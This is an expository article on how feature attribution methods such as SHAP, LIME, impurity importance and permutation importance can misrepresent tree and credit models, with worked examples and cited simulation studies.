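# When feature attribution explanations misrepresent why a model decided

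## What a feature attribution says and how it can be wrong

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input mattered to the model's output. In finance, these scores are the usual way to explain a model too complex for anyone to read. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The two most popular methods, which both score features, were a general ranking of feature importance (72%) and SHAP, described below (64%).

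Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whom to lend to. The bank's records list facts about each past borrower, called features (income, age, number of open accounts, missed payments), and whether that person repaid. A training procedure searches these records for a rule that predicts repayment well from the features, and the resulting rule is the trained model. Given a new applicant's features, the model outputs a prediction, usually a number such as an estimated chance of repayment. The bank compares this number with a cut-off and lends or refuses. Attributions normally explain the number, but the applicant cares about the refusal, which also depends on the cut-off.

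The applicant could read the reason directly from a model that was a short table of points, but many models are much more complex. Gradient boosting, the most common type in the Bank of England survey at 32% of all uses, adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, so income may enter the sum in hundreds of places. This complexity creates demand for post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training by probing or inspecting the finished model.

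A local attribution explains one prediction. In an example from the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), it might show that a refused applicant's income mattered most and that credit card debt contributed nothing. A global attribution summarises the model over many predictions. It might show that, across all of last year's applications, missed payments mattered most and age hardly at all. A common way to get a global score is to average the sizes of the local ones. The global ranking can differ a good deal from the local attribution for any one person. For example, past bankruptcies may be so rare that they barely affect the global ranking, but one could still account for nearly all of an applicant's low score.

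### The main scores

Impurity importance and permutation importance are both global scores. Impurity importance applies only to decision trees and to forests made of many trees. A tree sorts records through a series of splits, each of which uses a feature to divide a mixed group of repayers and defaulters into less mixed ones. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction in mixing from the splits that use it. Permutation importance works on any model. It measures how much accuracy the model loses when one feature's values, such as income, are shuffled among the records so that each person gets someone else's.

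SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a local method that divides the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to every possible subset of the others. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial records close to the applicant's, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Gradient scores measure how steeply the output changes when one input changes slightly, which requires a smooth model such as a neural network.

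These scores are in different units, and they can disagree even when all of them are correct. Suppose a model has accidentally learned to give some weight to the last digit of the application number. The digit shifts nearly everyone's prediction, so its SHAP score is not zero. But the digit is unrelated to repayment, so shuffling it among new records doesn't reduce accuracy on average, and its permutation importance is about zero. An auditor checking whether the model uses irrelevant features needs the SHAP score here, while the permutation score is more useful to an analyst who wants to know which facts help forecast repayment.

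### Three questions for one score

People use a feature attribution to try to answer at least three questions: what this model computed, what predicts the outcome in the world, and what the applicant could change to get a different decision.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes four ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the model's output. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or, in a stricter version, beyond what the other features supply. It is irrelevant to predictive risk if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it would not change the outcome. Functional relevance concerns what the model computed, while statistical and risk-based relevance concern prediction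 in the world. Causal relevance is only part of what the applicant needs to know, since the applicant also needs a change that is within reach and large enough to cross the cut-off.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the gap between explaining the model and explaining the world its well-known name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compared a version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features with one that accounts for them. First, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and reset up to ten of the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings that ignored correlations. Second, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the version that accounts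 for correlations recovered more of the 40. The model tended to pick a single gene from each correlated group, so a score that spread credit across the group misrepresented the model but was more useful for understanding the biology.

The loan half of this experiment shows that one version of SHAP is better at finding the inputs that change the model's output, but it does not show whether applicants could change those inputs themselves. The test reset features to their averages in the data, and the features included age, which no applicant can change. The choice between the two versions is still unsettled. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a paper on estimating attributions without access to the model, treats it as a known tension in the field.

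Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of those, 42% drew conclusions about the data, for example that one factor has a positive effect on customer satisfaction. Such a conclusion is justified only if the model captures the data correctly and the explanation captures the model correctly. When Ragodos and colleagues simulated simple linear data with known effects, SHAP and LIME scores often failed to match those effects even in sign. Part of the mismatch comes from misreading SHAP, which measures how having this value instead of a typical one changes the prediction. A below-average income therefore gets a negative score in a model where more income always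 raises the prediction. That score describes the prediction correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that income is harmful.

The step from prediction to advice can go wrong even when both links hold. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP project's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a subscription business, so that they knew the true cause of every renewal, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model's global SHAP chart ranked the customer's discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported highest. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because heavy users who need the product run into more bugs and report them. That pattern is useful to a finance team forecasting revenue, but useless to a team that wants to keep customers,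 since in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one had a negative effect. I think the advertising result is more worrying because it looks sensible. The model associated more advertising with more renewals, but the true effect was zero.

An explanation of why a credit applicant was refused often doesn't show how to reverse the decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on public credit data and listed the four top-scoring features for each person refused, as a lender might in a letter. They then checked whether any feasible change to one of those features alone would reverse the refusal. For a logistic regression model trained on home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature. This is partly because only 41.0% of the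 refused applicants had any single feature that would reverse the decision; another 36.8% needed to change two or more together, and 22.2% could not reverse it at all. Among the applicants who did have such a feature, SHAP's list included one for a little over half, and LIME's for fewer than one in five.

The attribution scores can still be right about the model. For example, age may really have lowered an applicant's predicted score. But a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, answers the applicant's question more directly. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) says that counterfactuals explain the decision made by applying a cut-off, while importance scores explain the predicted score. But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that advice of either kind works only if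 the change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do and the model hasn't changed when they reapply.

### Four kinds of failure

An attribution is unfaithful when it misdescribes what the model computes. For example, an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes a decision to the applicant's postcode when the bank's model ignores postcode. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the model is good. If a model makes decisions on poor grounds, a faithful attribution will show this, which is what an auditor should want.

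An attribution is unstable if it changes materially when it is recomputed or when the model is retrained. LIME draws its artificial records at random, and most practical versions of SHAP estimate their averages from a sample, so two runs for the same applicant may produce different top reasons. Stability is desirable, but it is weak evidence of anything else because, as Raskutti and colleagues note, a stable conclusion can consistently target the wrong notion of relevance.

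An attribution can also depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose an applicant earns £40,000, the average applicant earns £35,000 and the average approved borrower earns £50,000. In a model that rewards income, the applicant's income counts in their favour by comparison with all applicants, and against them by comparison with approved borrowers. Both calculations are exact, and each gives the same answer every time, so this is a different problem from instability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They list five places where a choice enters:

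- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, which supplies the comparison, as in the income example;
- the path, along which some gradient methods add up changes between the reference and the actual input;
- the perturbation distribution, which settles what counts as a nearby record;
- the conservation rule, which governs how some methods pass credit back through the layers of a neural network.

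How arbitrary a choice is depends on the question. Chen and colleagues defend SHAP by arguing that one version is better once the user has decided whether to explain the model or the data. Their defence works when the purpose is clear and the explainer states it. If a letter lists four reasons but no comparison group, the applicant can't tell which question those reasons answer.

The remaining failure is an attribution that is correct but irrelevant to the question. The bug reports are one example, and the applicant's age is another when the applicant wants to know what to do next. More computing power can reduce sampling noise but cannot make an attribution relevant.

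### Three models that agree

A small example makes it possible to keep these failures apart. Take two features, x1 and x2, both standardised, meaning rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and strongly correlated with each other. They might be the income on an applicant's tax return and the pay going into the applicant's bank account. Three models turn them into a credit score, where higher is better:

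- Model A outputs x1.
- Model B outputs x2.
- Model C outputs their average, (x1 + x2)/2.

An applicant with x1 = x2 = −1 gets a score of −1 from all three models. The scores are also close for most other applicants. The scores from Models A and B differ by x1 − x2, which has a standard deviation of about 0.32 if the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.95, compared with 1 for the scores themselves. Model C's score is halfway between the two.

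The models come apart on inputs that the data rarely contain:

| Inputs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as recorded: x1 = −1, x2 = −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only x1 changes: x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both change: x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raskutti and colleagues use an extreme version of nearly the same construction, in which x1 and x2 are identical. Once one feature is available, the other adds nothing to prediction, yet a model that averages them depends on both. If x1 always equals x2, you could not tell from any amount of data which formula the bank is using, because the formulas give different results only when x1 and x2 differ.

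The three models compute the score differently, but what predicts repayment is the same whichever model the bank picks, because it depends only on the data. What the applicant could change to raise the score depends on the model and on how the change happens. A pay rise would probably lift both features and so raise the score equally under all three models. But correcting a typing error in the tax-return figure would raise the score by the full amount under model A, by half as much under model C, and not at all under model B.

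## Impurity importance and its bias towards features with many values

Impurity importance, also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, is one of the fastest feature attributions to compute, because training a decision tree already measures how much each split helps and the score adds up those measurements. Reusing them also causes its main weakness, which is that the score measures how good a split is on the same training records that were used to choose it.

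### From one split to a score

Gini impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If a share p of a group of past borrowers defaulted, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. It is 0 when every borrower has the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for an even mix, such as 100 borrowers of whom 50 defaulted.

A split on whether borrowers had missed a payment before might separate 40 who had, 30 of whom defaulted, from 60 who had not, 20 of whom defaulted. The two groups have impurities of 0.375 and 0.444. Weighting each by its share of the borrowers gives 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.444 = 0.417, so the split lowers impurity by 0.083. The training procedure calculates this decrease for every possible cut on every feature (in a random forest, on a random selection of features at each step). It makes the cut with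 the largest decrease, then repeats the process within each of the two groups.

Splits further down the tree affect fewer borrowers, so they get less weight. If a split on income lowers the impurity of the group of 60 by 0.05, it adds 0.05 × 60/100 = 0.03 to income's total. A feature's importance in one tree is the sum of these weighted decreases over the splits that use it, and its importance in a forest is the average over the trees. Software often rescales the features' scores to add up to 1.

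Many forests keep splitting the data until each final group, called a leaf, contains only one outcome, so impurity has to fall from 0.5 to 0 whatever the features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that if every feature is noise, the features still share the entire decrease.

### Why noise with many values scores well

The training procedure takes the best cut it can find, so a feature with more possible cuts has more chances to look good by luck. A feature with two values offers only one cut, while a continuous feature with 100 different values offers 99, one between each pair of neighbouring values. A feature with 20 unordered categories, such as occupation, offers 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 ways to sort the categories into two groups, or just 19 if the software codes the categories as the numbers 1 to 20 and cuts only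 along that order. *Statistical Issues in Machine Learning* (Strobl, 2008) quotes the 1984 book by the method's inventors as saying that selection is "biased in favor of those variables having more values".

The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation, the first part of which is Strobl's. Suppose every borrower has a 50% chance of default regardless of the feature, so the true impurity is G = 0.5. A sample tends to look slightly purer than the population it came from, because luck pushes its default rate away from 50%. On average, a group of m records has a measured impurity of G − G/m. For one cut that somebody fixed in advance, dividing 100 records into groups of a and b:

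- Before the cut, the average measured impurity is G − G/100.
- After the cut, it is (a/100)(G − G/a) + (b/100)(G − G/b) = G − 2G/100.
- The decrease is G/100 = 0.005, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

The true decrease is zero, so all of this decrease is due to chance in the sample. Splitting the records into all 20 categories at once would subtract G/100 twenty times instead of twice, for an average decrease of 19G/100 = 0.095. A standard tree has to merge the categories into two groups, and the best split separates the categories with the highest default rates from those with the lowest. With about five borrowers in each category, these rates vary widely by chance. If they roughly follow a bell curve, cutting it in the middle preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance between categories. That gives a decrease of about 0.06, some twelve times as much as the fixed cut.

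To match it, a genuine two-valued feature that split the borrowers in half would need default rates of about 33% in one half and 67% in the other, and few facts on a loan application are that informative.

### Simulations with a known answer

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect on simulated data. Each dataset had 120 records, an outcome with two classes, and five features: a continuous one and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the "null case", no feature was related to the outcome, so a sound measure would give all five similar scores. In the "power case", only the two-valued feature affected the outcome. At the strongest setting, the probability of one outcome class was 30% for one of the feature's values and 70% for the other. The team ran each simulation 1,000 times.

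In the null case, impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the power case, it did not identify the informative feature even at the strongest setting, where that feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it was pure noise. Part of the reason is that a two-valued feature can split a group only once, because everyone in each resulting branch has the same value. All the remaining splits use other features and add to their scores instead.

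Permutation importance, the usual alternative, did better, with an average close to zero for the noise features. But the 20-category feature's scores varied so much from run to run that the feature could easily rank first in a single analysis, and an analyst normally has only one dataset.

Strobl and colleagues found a second source of bias in bootstrap sampling, separate from how trees choose their splits. A forest normally trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and has as many records as the original data. Some records appear two or three times and about 37% not at all. The duplicates exaggerate any chance association in the data. To isolate this effect, the team ran a chi-squared test of association between each noise feature and the outcome, without training any trees. On the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should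 be for noise. On bootstrap samples, they moved towards zero, most of all for features with many categories.

The proposed remedy has two parts, one for each source of bias. First, conditional inference trees choose the feature using a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, then find the best cut on it. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) describes this two-stage design as reducing the advantage of features with many values. Second, to address the bias from bootstrapping, each tree gets a sample of 63.2% of the records, drawn without replacement. When the real feature moved the chance of the outcome between 40% and 60%, permutation importance ranked it first in 73% of runs with the remedy and 41% with a standard forest. At the strongest setting, the rates were 99% and 93%.

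Collecting more records doesn't remove the bias. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that if no feature matters and the trees have limited depth, continuous features end up with all of the rescaled importance as the number of records grows, and categorical features with none. The raw impurity decreases shrink towards zero, but rescaling them to add up to 1 hides this.

They also worked out a case where both features affect the outcome. Let the outcome be X + Z + ε, where X is continuous, Z has two values, ε is random noise, and all three have the same variance. X and Z matter equally, but in a fully grown tree X gets two thirds of the importance and Z one third, because once the tree has split on Z, only X is left to fit the noise.

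### Depth, leaf size and left-out records

Noise features gain more importance when trees grow deeper. In a group of m records, a fixed cut on a noise feature lowers impurity by G/m on average. The score weights this by m/n, where n is the total number of records, so the cut adds about G/n whatever the size of the group, and deep trees contain many more such cuts. Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected total importance of all noise features, assuming that these are independent of the relevant ones. The limit is proportional to d × log(np)/s, where d is the maximum depth, p is the number of features and s is the minimum leaf size. When they repeated a version of the Strobl simulation with 200 records and raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, the importance of the noise features dropped sharply.

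Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, had already recommended stopping early because small groups give unreliable estimates of impurity. Louppe also disputes that biased selection is the root of the problem. Trees that choose their features at random, with no competition for the best cut, still give more importance to features with many values. Competition makes the bias worse because an overestimated feature also gets picked more often. The calculation above supports this view, since the 0.095 for a full split into 20 categories involves no search.

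Stopping early can make a forest less accurate, because accuracy often depends on deep trees. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a correction that doesn't change the trees. They showed that impurity importance equals the covariance, over the training records, between the outcome and the amount by which the feature's splits raise or lower the tree's prediction. Their correction is to calculate this covariance on the records left out of the tree's sample. Splits on a noise feature still change the predictions for those records, but the changes are unrelated to the outcomes, so the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. Recalculating the impurity decreases on left-out records doesn't work nearly as well, because a decrease can never be negative, so chance decreases add up instead of cancelling.

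The main test used 1,000 simulated records and 50 features, the first with two values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features influenced the outcome, and the other 45 were noise. The table gives the probability that a relevant feature outranks a noise feature, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Leaves as small as 1 record | Leaves of at least 100 records |
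|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity importance recalculated on left-out records | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Correction by Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With deep trees, impurity importance ranked noise above a real feature 88% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the real features all had few values and a weak effect. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result of permutation importance to the weak effect, because shuffling a feature can't reduce a forest's accuracy much if the forest is barely accurate. On data from the fruit fly genome, where the features were measurements instead of categories, impurity importance with deep trees scored 0.60 and the correction scored 0.87.

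### SHAP scores from the same trees

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that SHAP has the same problem, even though it doesn't use impurity. Loecher trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, class and an arbitrary passenger number. SHAP gave the passenger number a clearly non-zero global importance. In a repeat of the Strobl simulations, SHAP strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, much as impurity importance did.

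The trees had fitted noise in the training records, and the SHAP scores reflected the resulting differences in prediction. Calculating the scores only on left-out records was not enough to fix this. Because the usual global score ignores the signs of the local scores, a feature that pushes predictions up and down at random still looks important. Loecher therefore multiplied each local score by the person's actual outcome before averaging, which makes random pushes cancel, as in the correction by Li and colleagues. On the left-out records, this eliminated the passenger number's spurious importance.

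In Loecher's version of the 50-feature test, SHAP ranked a real feature above a noise feature 56% of the time on training records and 73% of the time on left-out records. The best correction of impurity importance, which combines both sets of records, reached 92%.

The bias appeared smaller in a more recent version of the test. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 records instead of 1,000, and ordinary SHAP scored 0.82. A version based on left-out records scored 0.85. The paper's own method calculates how far each feature's score could move if a couple of records with unknown outcomes were added to the leaves, then uses the value closest to zero. It scored 0.83, while another published correction scored 0.79, worse than ordinary SHAP. These are averages over only five repetitions, so the order of the methods could easily change. But the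 results suggest that the bias in SHAP can be small when there is enough data, and that some corrections aren't worth using.

### Noise as a remedy, and what the software does

Li and Melikechi propose a much simpler fix, adding a tiny random number to every categorical feature before training. A two-valued feature coded as 0 and 1 then has as many different values as there are records, and so as many possible cuts as a continuous feature. The random numbers are at most 0.0001 in size, so the original categories remain distinguishable. Adding them barely changed prediction accuracy across 51 public datasets.

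They encountered the problem when predicting survival for 306 patients with bladder cancer from 425 features, almost all of them continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. The stage of the cancer, recorded at three levels, is a well-established predictor, but a standard forest gave it a median rank of 36 over 50 repetitions. With added noise, its median rank was 1. A conditional inference forest, the remedy from 2007, did no better here, with a median rank of 40.5.

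Another of their tests used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. They added an uninformative copy of each feature, made by shuffling its values, and ran a selection procedure meant to limit false discoveries to 10%. With ordinary impurity importance, the procedure selected 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies on average, always including the copies of all three continuous features. With added noise, it selected no shuffled copies.

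The remedy spreads the bias evenly. In the example with X + Z + ε, X and Z now get half the importance each, which ranks them correctly, but both scores still include credit for fitting ε. The remedy also made little difference to the rankings from XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, though boosted trees can still show the bias. In a small example in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023), two features unrelated to the outcome, one continuous and one with six categories, scored higher than a two-valued feature.

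The widely used Python library scikit-learn still reports impurity importance by default, in the feature_importances_ attribute of a trained forest. The documentation page *Feature importances with a forest of trees* warns that these scores "can be misleading for high cardinality features (many unique values)" and recommends permutation importance instead, but users who only read the attribute in code won't see this warning. The library also grows trees until their leaves are pure by default, which is when the bias is worst.

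A popular safeguard, recommended by *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, is to add a column of random numbers and drop every feature that scores below it. With impurity importance, however, a useful two-valued feature could score below the random column, which is continuous and so gets the full benefit of the bias. It is fairer to compare each feature with a shuffled copy of itself, which has the same number of values.

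### Does the score misrepresent the model?

A reasonable defence of impurity importance is that it describes the trees correctly, because they did split on the noise. In the example with X + Z + ε, the fully grown tree predicts a new case by copying the outcome of a similar training record, including that record's ε. Its predictions therefore vary with X both because X has a real effect and because the tree fitted noise along X. An importance of two thirds for X is accurate for this tree, although it is a poor description of how the outcome actually depends on X.

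The same defence applies to SHAP's non-zero score for the passenger number. The forest used the number, so changing it can change a prediction. Like the last digit of the application number in the earlier lending example, the passenger number is functionally relevant but statistically irrelevant. Loecher calls the score a violation of SHAP's missingness property, which on Loecher's reading requires a score of zero for uninformative features, but a correction that removes the score would hide a real defect from an auditor.

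The bias is a real defect because splits on noise make predictions worse. At the strongest setting of the Strobl simulation, where the best possible error rate is 30%, standard forests misclassified 40.3% of new cases and conditional inference forests with subsampling misclassified 33.8%. Strobl and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard forests' preference for noise features with many categories. Similarly, according to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with no predictive value can get a high importance score if the model is flexible enough to overfit with it.

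The defence is weaker for a whole forest, which averages the predictions of its trees. One tree may by chance treat an occupation as risky and another as safe, and averaging partly cancels these errors. The impurity decreases behind them are all positive, so they never cancel. Impurity importance can therefore exaggerate how much the forest's output depends on a noise feature, misdescribing the model as well as the world. Loecher calls this "interpretational overfitting". SHAP is less prone to it, because a feature's positive and negative contributions can offset each other across trees before their absolute values are taken.

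The remedies differ in which model they describe. The corrections by Li and colleagues and by Loecher use the existing trees and measure how far a feature's influence on them carries over to new records. Conditional inference trees and added noise require training a new forest. The new forest may well give a better account of what predicts repayment, but a bank that refused applicants with the old forest can't use the new one to explain those refusals.

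## Permutation importance when features are correlated

Computing permutation importance on records that the model never saw in training removes much of the bias found in impurity scores, but correlation between features causes a separate problem. Shuffling one feature breaks its links with the other features as well as with the outcome, which can make its score far too high or far too low.

### The calculation

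scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the steps. Measure how well the model predicts on a set of records, using accuracy or any other performance measure, and call the result s. Shuffle the column for one feature, leave the other columns alone and measure again. Repeat the shuffle K times, since a single one may be lucky, and take the average loss:

importance = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K

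The model is not retrained when a feature is shuffled. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes progression explains 0.356 of the variance among held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles of body mass index, that share falls by 0.176 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.048. A feature's score also depends on the performance measure. The patient's sex has a clearly positive score for variance explained, but not for percentage error.

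Held-out records don't contain the chance patterns that inflate impurity scores. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features, shuffling it in held-out records produces records that are statistically just like the originals, so the expected drop in performance is zero however many values the feature has. Shuffling the same feature in the training records would break any patterns the model had memorised from it, making the feature look useful. A feature that scores well on training data and poorly on held-out data may therefore be a source of overfitting.

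### Records that never occur

Suppose one borrower repays about £45 a month on a two-year £1,000 loan, while another repays £2,200 a month on a £400,000 mortgage. Shuffling the repayment column can produce a £1,000 loan with a monthly repayment of £2,200, more than double the amount borrowed. No lender makes such loans, so the training data has no outcomes for them. The model still returns a prediction, which counts towards the permutation score as much as any other. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give other examples of impossible records that shuffling can create, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

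The effect on importance scores depends on how the model extrapolates, meaning how it predicts far from its training data. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) generated two strongly correlated features and an outcome that depended only on the first, then trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks. Where one feature is high and the other low, some trees in a forest base their prediction on records with a similar first feature and others on records with a similar second feature. The forest's predictions there therefore vary with the second feature, which inflates that feature's importance. The networks' predictions differed more from one another farther from the data, and this variation also raises apparent importance.

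Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in a dataset of Boston house prices. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in test data. When they shuffled the share of land zoned for large lots, the mean squared error rose by about 220. Guessing the average price every time would have given an error of only about 84, the variance of the prices. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72. Restricting the shuffle made much less difference for a random forest, because its predictions are averages of observed prices and can't fall outside the range of those prices.

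The score of 220 is faithful in a narrow sense, because the regression does compute absurd prices for impossible houses. But the score has very little to do with the prices the regression gives to real houses.

### Near-duplicates that stand in for each other

Correlation can also lower importance scores. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest to classify breast tumours from measurements that overlap heavily. The forest is 97% accurate on test data, yet shuffling any single feature in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. Each feature looks dispensable, though the model needs some of them. Each split chooses from a random selection of features, so the trees use many of the overlapping measurements. When one is shuffled, the others still carry most of the information.

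The table gives the average squared change in output after shuffling for the three credit-score models from earlier (A outputs x1, B outputs x2 and C outputs their average), when the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.95. Shuffling both together gives each applicant another applicant's pair of values. In the last column, x1 is swapped only between applicants with the same x2.

| Model | Shuffle x1 | Shuffle x2 | Shuffle both together | Shuffle x1 among applicants with the same x2 |
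|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

Model C's separate scores add up to 1, about half the score for shuffling both features together. The shortfall grows quickly with more near-duplicates. If a model averages k almost identical features, each has a weight of 1/k. The score squares the change in the prediction, so each feature gets only 1/k² of the group's score, or 1% when there are ten.

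Advice on permutation importance for correlated features can look contradictory. According to scikit-learn's documentation, correlated features get scores that are too low, while Hooker and colleagues found that shuffling can vastly overstate their importance. Both effects occur, sometimes in the same model, and an analyst can't tell from a single score which was larger.

### Conditional shuffling and retraining

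Hooker and colleagues recommend methods that need at least one more model. Conditional shuffling replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features, so a £1,000 loan gets the repayment of another loan of similar size and length. This requires a model of which values are plausible. The other main option is to drop the feature, train a new model without it and measure how much accuracy falls. A variant shuffles the feature's column instead of dropping it, then retrains.

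For linear models, they proved that all of these give approximately the same score, up to a factor of two. The score is proportional to the square of the feature's coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In simulations with forests, neural networks and linear models, the methods also ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and all ranked two features lower when those two were strongly correlated.

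The methods still suit different purposes:

- Plain shuffling estimates how much the existing model relies on a feature when that feature varies independently of the others, including in combinations that never occur.
- Conditional shuffling estimates how much the existing model relies on information that the feature adds to the others, using realistic records.
- Dropping and retraining estimates what the bank would lose by no longer collecting the feature, which depends on the data and the training procedure more than on the model now in use.

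If the bank used Model A, dropped x1 (the income on the tax return) and retrained, it would get a model close to Model B with almost the same accuracy. The bank could conclude that it doesn't need x1, but it would be wrong to tell an applicant refused by Model A that this income played no part in the decision.

The difference also matters for choosing features. Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its values, but low when they also retrained the model. An analyst who relied on the first ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year.

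Researchers disagree about whether the lower scores are a correction or a new error. Borgonovo and colleagues hold that a feature's importance score should measure the information that only that feature provides. They repeated a test by Hooker and colleagues in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. When the correlation between the first feature, which has a weight of 1, and the second rises from 0 to 0.9, the first feature's true importance by this standard falls from 0.167 to 0.033. A feature with a weight of 0.5 then scores higher, at 0.044.

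Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such underestimation just as worrying as extrapolation. They propose moving a feature in small steps close to real records and adding up the changes in the prediction. They tested this on 100 neural networks, each trained on a new sample of 200 records in which two nearly identical features had about equal effects on the outcome. Plain shuffling gave the two features similar scores on average (0.47 and 0.51), but in the worst run the scores were 0.20 and 0.93. With their method, the worst run gave 0.20 and 0.38. Since both methods scored the same networks, much of the extra variation under shuffling probably came from extrapolation.

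Borgonovo and colleagues also tried scores built from small steps. One of these gave the correlated features the same importance as uncorrelated features with equal weights. They consider this a flaw, but Zhu and Apley think a good score should do this. The two groups want to measure different things, so more experiments won't settle the disagreement.

A plain score far above the conditional one isn't enough to show that extrapolation distorted the plain score, because such a gap appears whenever features are correlated and the model uses them. In the table, x1 has a plain score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.20 under Model A, even though Model A is a simple formula that gives no strange predictions anywhere. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for extrapolation, nevertheless takes this kind of gap as a sign that the plain score is inflated.

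Conditional shuffling also has practical difficulties. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a common shortcut: predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the possible range, so they first convert each feature to a bell curve. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if a particular model of the dependence between features holds. Still, the result can depend heavily on the method. For the zoning feature in the Boston regression, this procedure gave 0.72, while another restricted shuffle that also used the bell-curve conversion gave 54. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) adds that standard significance tests are invalid for conditional scores.

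An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for computing these scores, calls this relative feature importance. For example, the shuffle could keep repayments consistent with loan amounts but ignore their link with income.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England published *Explainability in machine learning*, which includes a simulation suggesting that even weak correlation can make an importance ranking unreliable. They generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 records and 50 features. The features were independent in one kind and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was always a linear combination of the features plus noise.

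They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and explained each with permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They then compared each method's ranking with the order of the coefficients used to generate the data, for the top ten features. Agreement was measured on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Over 500 runs, it was close to 1 when features were independent. When features were correlated, the medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three strongest features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

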